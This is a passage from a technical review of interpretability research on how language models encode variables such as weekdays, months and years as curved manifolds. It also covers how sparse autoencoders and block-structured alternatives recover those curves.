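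The circles are not flat, however. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same kind of activations in three dimensions instead of two, and the loops for weekdays and months bent up and down in the third. The years lay along an open curve, almost exactly in order (rank correlation above 0.99). Modell and his co-authors also found that in a text embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, the vectors for colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel.

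Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote template sentences that vary mainly in one concept and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B. The colours, which varied in lightness as well as hue, lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope, since nobody has established that real activations are smooth in the strict mathematical sense.

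In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations for months, years and US states, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". Some of the structure they found came from the tokens rather than the meaning. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 produce similar activations. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their plots.

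| Variable | Shape | Model and layer | How researchers saw it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, months | Circle | GPT-2 small, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Groups of autoencoder atoms, then principal components | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | Open curve | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Three-dimensional plot | Modell and colleagues |
| Colour names, dates | Loop | text-embedding-large-3, output | Principal components | Modell and colleagues |
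| Age, temperature | Curve | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Principal components of template sentences | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colour with lightness | Paraboloid | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | Principal components of template sentences | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Months; years 1700–2020 | Loop; rippled open curve | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Principal components at the last token | Karkada and colleagues |

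Other groups have found helices for numbers and curves for character counts.

### Finding the shape when the variable is known

The simplest method is to write many sentences for each value of the variable, average the activations for each value, and plot these averages, called centroids, on their leading principal components. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) built a weekday ring for Llama-3.1-8B from 20 templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train". With another set of prompts, they measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, compared with 51.4 degrees if the days were evenly spaced around a circle.

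Averaging removes much of the variation between sentences about the same day, but the variable of interest may not be what varies most. In GPT-2, for example, the weekday circle appeared in the second and third components. A plot also doesn't measure how much better a circle fits than a horseshoe.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, provide such a measure. The researcher proposes a shape by stating how far apart any two values should be. If $y$ runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the hypothesis of a circle is

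$$d(y_i, y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|,$$

which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The method then looks for a linear map $W$, here into three dimensions, that reproduces these distances by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2.$$

The score, called stress, is the remaining error in the distances on held-out activations, as a share of the total:

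$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W x_i - W x_j\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, fitted language models' activations. Their prompts described three people doing something on different dates and then asked about one of them. When the question was who acted first, the activations at the last token fitted a circle best. When the question was who was born in spring, the activations for the same dates formed separate clusters. The shape depends on the question as well as the variable. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but this may be because the researchers spaced the durations in their dataset logarithmically. Most results agreed across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and across Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

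Candidate shapes often have close scores. For city locations in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the runner-up 2.12, where the score is $-\log S$ and higher is better. Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times to rank the shapes. Even if resampling shows that a small difference is consistent, the difference may not matter for the model's computation, and the true shape may not be among the candidates. The evidence that some structure exists is much clearer. In a control on durations, shuffled labels scored about 0.5, while the real labels scored 2.2 to 2.6.

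Neither method separates the variable from everything else in the activation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from an explicit model of the mixture:

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta.$$

Here $z$ is the variable's value, $\phi(z)$ traces the manifold, and $\eta$ is the rest of the activation, which the model assumes to be independent of $z$. The manifold can be written as

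$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where each $u_k$ is a fixed direction and each $f_k$ is an ordinary function of the value. For a circle, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the cosine and the sine.

The estimator first finds the functions and then the directions. For each $k$ it chooses a function $f$ together with a linear probe $w, b$ so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(z) - w^\top x - b\right)^2\right],$$

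where $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the functions already found. An ordinary probe for the year would fix $f(z) = z$ and fit only $w$ and $b$. For a given probe, the best $f$ is the average of $w^\top x + b$ at each value of $z$. Since $\eta$ is independent of $z$, it adds only a constant to this average, so $f$ must be a combination of the manifold's own coordinates. The second step regresses the activations on each $f_k(z)$ to obtain $u_k$, and $\eta$ averages out again. With finite data, Modell builds $f$ from smooth splines, penalises sharp bends and large probe weights, and obtains the functions from an eigenvalue problem.

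Modell fitted this probe to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The best five functions of time could be recombined to pick out individual decades, and 32 functions of location picked out many of the states. An ordinary probe for the year, or for latitude and longitude, would have missed these functions. For a large model the method may need tens of thousands of examples. The independence assumption is also doubtful here. Musical genres change over time, so genre information in the activations has a different average in each decade, and the probe will count that average as part of the time curve.

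### Belief states, predicted before anyone looked

An older result is stricter in one respect, because the researchers derived a complicated shape in advance. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can hold a belief, which is a list $p$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After the token $x$, the belief becomes

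$$p' = \frac{p\,T^{(x)}}{p\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen no output gives each of the three states a probability of one third, and so expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit is next, and again expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. These two beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the tokens after it.

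In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

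A second process had 36 beliefs, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. All the layers together contained the geometry of these beliefs, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) better than they matched differences in the next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

Researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden process behind it. But they can count words, and those counts are enough to explain many of the shapes in the table.

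### What distance along a curve means

Modell and colleagues treat a variable as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. They write $\phi(z)$ for the direction that represents the value $z$, scaled to length 1. The first of their two assumptions is that $\phi$ is continuous and gives every value its own point. The points $\phi(z)$ then form a curve with the same topology as the variable, so a cyclic variable gives a loop and an interval gives an open curve.

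The second assumption concerns nearby values. The cosine similarity of their representations should depend only on the distance $d$ between them, through some function $g(d^2)$ that falls as $d$ grows from zero. For vectors of length 1 this means

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A small step $d$ in the variable therefore produces a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space, and the factor $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ is the same everywhere. Adding up small steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between values.

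This does not hold for straight-line distance. On a loop with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)/\sqrt{2}$, points a quarter of a turn apart are separated by 1.73, but points half a turn apart are separated by only 1.41. The loop folds back towards itself, so activations for distant values can be closer together than activations for nearer ones.

To test the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured distances through the resulting network. For dates, these distances were close to proportional to the number of days between them (correlation 0.97). For years in GPT-2, the distances were not proportional to elapsed time, because consecutive later years were farther apart. Measuring time as $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ raised the correlation to 0.99. This fit is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because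 they chose the scale after equal spacing had failed. If the logarithmic scale is right, moving from 1998 to 1999 covers almost six times the distance of moving from 1900 to 1901, so moving an activation a fixed distance along the curve changes the year by less in later decades.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why a curve would bend through more dimensions than necessary. Later layers read activations through linear maps. If the years lay along a straight line, a linear map could extract only a quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year. Extra bends let it extract other functions of the year, such as one that peaks in the 1940s.

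### Why word statistics produce circles

The theory of distances describes a curve without saying why training should produce it. Karkada and colleagues derive the curve from the text itself. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. The quantity

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

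is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec approximately learn vectors whose inner products reproduce $M$. The coordinates of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of $M$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that $n$ words form a cycle and that $M$ depends only on how far apart they are on it. January and February then have the same value as November and December. Write $M_{jk} = c(j-k)$, where $c$ is the same in both directions and repeats after $n$ steps. Multiplying $M$ by a cosine wave with $q$ cycles, and setting $m = j - k$, gives

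$$\sum_k c(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi q k}{n} = \sum_m c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi q (j-m)}{n}.$$

The formula for the cosine of a difference splits the right-hand side into two sums. One contains $c(m)\sin(2\pi q m/n)$, and it vanishes because the terms for $m$ and $-m$ cancel. What remains is

$$\lambda_q \cos\frac{2\pi q j}{n}, \qquad \lambda_q = \sum_m c(m)\cos\frac{2\pi q m}{n}.$$

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine wave is one too, with the same eigenvalue. Together they place word $j$ on a circle:

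$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_q}{n}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi q j}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi q j}{n}\right).$$

For the seven weekdays, suppose $c$ is 1 for a day with itself and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days one, two and three apart. The eigenvalues for $q = 1, 2, 3$ are then 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36, and the circles have radii of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.32. A two-dimensional plot shows only the first circle, which accounts for 61% of the variance between the days. The days go around the second circle twice a week and the third three times, as with the extra circles in the head-direction ring. These two circles would produce bends like those that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral.

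Moving one day ahead rotates the representation by 51.4 degrees in the first circle's plane, 102.9 degrees in the second and 154.3 degrees in the third. An intervention that rotates it only in the first plane leaves the other two encoding the old day.

Years don't wrap around, so the calculation for them is harder. Karkada and colleagues find waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles and that trace an open curve with ripples. The curve for Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, where the number of articles breaks the symmetry between years. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read the year from such a curve. A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more components, so a successful linear probe is no evidence that the years are encoded along a straight line.

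Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. When they erased every statistic about pairs of months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order around a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". If each word $i$ has a favoured time of year $t_i$ and its frequency rises around that time, the association between any two words depends only on the difference between their times, which gives the same cyclic symmetry over a much larger set of words. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the entries for pairs of months changes little. Adding ten highly seasonal words to the months restored the circle, but adding number words did not.

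Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They first repeated the months result on a smaller Wikipedia sample, where cyclic symmetry explained 87% of the variation in the month statistics. Moving forward one month rotated the embeddings by a median of 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 in the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. For major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, the symmetries are transposition and inversion. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, and the chord embeddings matched them closely. For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetry is rotation in three dimensions. Here the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere, and they found these in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined.

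The proofs cover word embedding models, not transformers. They also assume that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. Karkada and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, where their predictions get the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right but usually get the absolute size wrong. For Gemma, the evidence is that the predicted and recorded shapes match closely. The match also depends on context. In word embeddings, "may" distorts the month circle because the word usually doesn't refer to the month. In Gemma, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which counts of word pairs cannot explain.

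### Correlated features in superposition

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same circle by starting from the theory of superposition. In the usual account, nearly perpendicular directions limit interference between features, which does not explain why months form a ring.

Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. The input $f$ has 10,000 entries, each 1 if a given word appears in the passage and 0 if not. The network compresses it to 1,000 numbers and rebuilds entry $i$ as

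$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$. The sum is the interference. If the words were independent it would be noise, but "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas". The network benefits from giving related words related directions. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

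This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Giving each of $d$ words its own direction of length about 1 makes the squared weights add up to about $d$. Projecting the words onto the $m$ leading principal components reduces this sum to $m$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours the correlated arrangement, and so does a small $m$.

The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In a synthetic test with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged them in a circle with fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and along twelve perpendicular directions with twelve. The two theories differ on this point. A word embedding model fits the co-occurrence values, so it keeps the circle however many dimensions it has, whereas an autoencoder that can store every word separately does not need it. It is unclear which of the two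 a large transformer resembles more.

### Whether the model computes with the circle

A network trained only to compress lists of words can place the months on a circle because of word statistics, even though it never has to count forward from one month to another. Finding this circle in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic.

Circles can also arise because a task requires them. Prieto and colleagues point to networks trained on modular addition, which develop circles although their training data contain no correlations between the numbers. When they kept only the sine and cosine coordinates in such a network, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%, and removing only those coordinates lowered it to 3%. They propose asking whether a shape reflects which inputs occur together. This doesn't settle why a language model represents months in a circle, because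 month names are correlated in text and the model also has to answer questions about them.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Around layer 18, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the model's circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the plain sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. They found the circle at the starting month's token throughout the layers, but could not reliably detect one for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model may still use August's position on the circle to get the number 8.

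Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspace that their method had found for dates, and the model's accuracy fell. The same noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. The model therefore needs the information in the date subspace, but this experiment doesn't show whether it matters how the dates are arranged there.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Modell added vectors from the fitted time curve to the last token of a title to change the release year Llama 2-7b gave. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, became much weaker after layer 15, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Yet the probe recovered the time curve at that token about as well in the later layers as in the middle ones. By then the model had probably copied the date to later tokens, so the curve at the title's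 last token no longer affected the answer.

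## What sparse autoencoders recover from a curved code

Researchers found most of the curves described so far by picking a variable, such as the month, and looking for its shape. A sparse autoencoder can find variables that nobody picked in advance. But it describes each activation as a sum of single directions, called atoms, so a curve such as a circle can appear in its dictionary only as a group of atoms.

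### Finding circles by clustering atoms

A search for multidimensional features needs a test that tells a real one from a bundle of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues start from their definition of a reducible feature $\mathbf{f}$, which a rotation and shift can split into simpler parts $a$ and $b$. The joint distribution of the parts, over the inputs where the feature is active, then takes one of two forms:

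$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

In the separable form, on the left, the parts are independent. In a mixture, on the right, $b$ is exactly zero for a share $w$ of the inputs, and the other inputs never produce the same vectors as that share. If every dog breed had its own direction, the breeds would form a mixture, because the "poodle" coordinate would be zero for every text about another breed.

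Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues soften them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations $R$, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_R I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{v,c}\ \Pr\left(|v\cdot \mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot \mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right),$$

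with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

The search groups atoms that point in similar directions. Two atoms can span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at most points, which the sparsity term penalizes. Training tends instead to spread many atoms around the circle, so that each point needs only a few nearby ones. Neighbouring atoms then have a high cosine similarity and end up in the same cluster. In a test on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the clusters matched the planes exactly.

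For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone. They found the weekdays, months and years by looking through plots of roughly half the clusters. They then ranked all the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, and these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. A second way of combining the scores put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The scores broadly agree with what they had spotted by eye, but someone relying on the second ranking alone could easily have missed the months.

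They found very few other multidimensional features. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and saw only the weekdays and months clearly. They write that they do not know why. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

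Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to suspect the clustering, which is that the atoms for one curve need not point in similar directions. They start from a model in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each variable has its own manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and $S$ lists the few variables present in a given input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

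The best outcome for an autoencoder is what they call capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. The autoencoder captures the manifold if one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ atoms can rebuild every point $m$ on it to within a small error:

$$\Big\lVert m - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(m)\,D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $D_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(m)$ is its coefficient. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. Some $k$ atoms must span the manifold's subspace exactly, the autoencoder must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must stay below $1/(2k-1)$. The capture error is then at most a constant times $\lambda$.

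These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3, so any two atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. Seven atoms placed at the weekdays would exceed this limit, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that can use negative coefficients, which most sparse autoencoders cannot. With only positive coefficients, two atoms can reach just the wedge of the plane between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. In a toy experiment by Engels and colleagues, an autoencoder needed only two atoms because its constant offset shifted the circle, but a real autoencoder has one offset for all its curves.

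When more than $k$ atoms represent a curve, training can assign different atoms to different stretches of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and compare it to the tuning curves of neurons. Tiling comes in two forms, shattering and dilution.

| Outcome | Atoms for the whole curve | Atoms active at one point | Pairs of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most $k$ | The whole group | Fire together |
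| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or very few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | An overlapping subset that changes along the curve | Some fire together, others exclude each other |

All three can occur with low reconstruction error. Dilution is the hardest to interpret, because the atoms neither work as a fixed set of axes nor divide the curve neatly between them.

### How the outcome depends on sparsity

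Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with a known right answer to see which outcome training produces. It has 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and straight segments, each placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point in the evaluation set is the sum of points on four of them. The autoencoders had 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. To score a manifold, they picked the few atoms whose directions best explained its true contribution and measured how much of that contribution those atoms rebuilt on their own.

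The score peaked when the budget allowed about four active atoms, and fell on either side. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share atoms, and with many more, redundant atoms fired at every point. Bhalla and colleagues describe the middle range as capture, but a budget of four can't capture the manifolds completely. The eight kinds of manifold need 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them takes about ten atoms, and a budget of four leaves only one for each. The groups of atoms were easiest to tell apart at budgets of about 8 to 16. In a language model, nobody knows how many variables are present at a given token or how many dimensions each one needs, so there is no obvious way to choose the budget.

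Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the manifolds compactly. Adding atoms one at a time kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it occupies, which is the characteristic sign of dilution. On the curve for years, some atoms fired on years with a particular final digit, while others followed the decade. The digit atoms may partly reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens, as Karkada and colleagues found for years in Gemma.

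### Grouping atoms by when they fire

Similarity is an unreliable way to group the atoms of one curve, because two atoms that capture a circle can be perpendicular, with a similarity of zero. The clustering of Engels and colleagues would then separate them. Grouping atoms that fire together works better, but a raw count of joint firings also picks up atoms that fire on almost every input and pairs linked only through a third atom.

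Bhalla and colleagues deal with this by fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists have applied to groups of neurons. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability $p(s)$ that satisfies

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j J_{ij}.$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between atoms $i$ and $j$, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. An algorithm then groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign, because the atoms of a shattered curve exclude each other, which makes their couplings strongly negative.

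One test compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activations both failed to separate the three groups. The Ising couplings separated them, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does. The test is small, and it doesn't establish that the more elaborate Ising model is necessary.

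When applied to a whole autoencoder, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group nobody was looking for that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because the mixed couplings of a diluted curve blur the groups.

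### Why single atoms mislead

Consider again the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, with one atom for each day. The activation is at Monday, $(1, 0)$, and a researcher raises the coefficient of the Thursday atom from zero to $\alpha$, hoping to turn Monday into Thursday. The new activation is

$$(1, 0) + \alpha\,(-0.901,\ 0.434).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the radius shrinks to 0.45 and the angle is 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday. At $\alpha = 2$ the radius is 1.18 and the angle is 133 degrees, still short of Thursday's 154. At $\alpha = 3$ the angle is 143 degrees, but the radius grows to 2.14. The activation never reaches Thursday, however large $\alpha$ is, because the Monday atom is still active. The researcher would also have to set Monday's coefficient to zero, and in a diluted code would have to change a set of atoms in the right proportions.

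Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains earlier reports that steering with single atoms is often ineffective or brittle. This is plausible, but their steering experiments moved activations between centroids, so they have not tested the explanation on atoms.

Labels have a similar problem. In automated interpretability, a language model typically reads the texts on which an atom fires most strongly and writes a short description. For one of the year atoms in Llama, the description might be "years ending in 3". That would be accurate, but it would not show that the atom is part of a curve through two centuries. Someone reading the labels one by one would see seemingly unrelated date features. For an atom with a less regular response, the description could be wrong.

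Bhalla and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders on the grounds that an accurate reconstruction has the same geometry as the original activations. In their view, the coefficients taken together must still contain the information about the curve, and the mistake is to read or change them one at a time. Some evidence supports this. Different autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama had atoms that matched only weakly, but their activations agreed closely on the points of any one manifold. Engels and colleagues also changed Mistral 7B's answers by intervening in the weekday plane that their cluster of atoms defined. But a reconstruction score such as 85% of variance explained is an average over all kinds of text. One variable accounts for a small part of that variance, so an autoencoder could reach 85% and still reconstruct a particular curve badly.

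### Whether curves use up the dictionary

Every extra atom that tiles a common curve is unavailable for a rarer feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how much this costs as autoencoders grow. They assume that each atom serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ atoms among the features so as to minimise

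$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it when it has $n_i$ atoms.

A one-dimensional feature that is simply present or absent needs a single atom, so a larger dictionary picks up rarer features one by one. On a curve, further atoms may keep reducing the loss. Suppose that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with the features in order of frequency, and that the loss on each falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best division, one more atom must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. This makes $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ equal for all features, so

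$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and most of the new atoms go to the common curves. Michaud and colleagues roughly estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7, from how often the atoms of real autoencoders fire, and $\beta$ at 0.05, from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with ten times as many atoms finds only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and all the others were one-dimensional, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

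Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, and their best evidence suggests that it may not. The hollow spheres had a fixed radius. When the researchers let the radius vary, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features do vary in this way. In GPT-2, for example, the leading component of the weekday cluster is the strength of the feature, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle. Dense tiling should also produce atoms nearly identical to their neighbours, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B.

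The diluted curves in Llama don't exactly fit the reassuring picture, because the autoencoders use many more atoms to represent them than their dimension requires. But those autoencoders had at most 65,536 atoms, too few to show what would happen at the scale of the simulation.

### Autoencoders designed for curves

If the trouble comes from one-dimensional atoms, the natural remedy is a larger unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each atom with a block of $b$ directions that spans a small subspace. The reconstruction is

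$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ contains $b$ coefficients, which can be positive or negative. In two of their three versions, the autoencoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors $z_g$ and sets the rest to zero. The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the variable, and its position within the block gives the value. Sparsity applies to the choice of blocks, so nothing discourages the model from using all the directions inside one.

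Blocks also shorten the description of an activation. Part of that description specifies which items are active. Picking 10 three-dimensional blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while picking 30 atoms out of 3,000 takes 239, although both use 30 directions. On DINOv3, a vision model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions overall. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three.

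On synthetic sums of manifolds, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A competing design that assigns each activation to one of many subspaces recovered only 38%, because the activations summed contributions from several manifolds. Decoding the same subspaces as a sum raised this to 88%.

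Fel and colleagues also re-examined InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curved lines at different orientations. Sparse autoencoders had also split the orientations among separate atoms, but one block covered all 360 degrees. As the line made one full turn, the activations within that block went around one circle once, a second circle twice and a third three times. These circles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. Word statistics predict the same pattern of extra circles for the weekdays.

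*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a more modest result on its own benchmark of 128 features, half of them curved. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for single atoms and 65% for atoms grouped after training. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped atoms dropped to 59% and the blocks stayed at 77%. Some manifolds were still split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule that stops two overlapping blocks from being active on the same input and eventually gives the feature to whichever block wins more often. This raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. In blocks trained on real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks, and the researchers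 had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

The design that Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, tested on a language model works differently. Each item in their dictionary is a matrix $W_i$, and its activation is $x^\top W_i x$, a quadratic function of the input. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, the matrix $v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top$ gives

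$$(v_1\cdot x)^2 + (v_2\cdot x)^2,$$

which is the squared distance from the centre. It is the same for all seven weekdays, so one item can detect that some weekday is present, and the position of $x$ in the plane gives the day.

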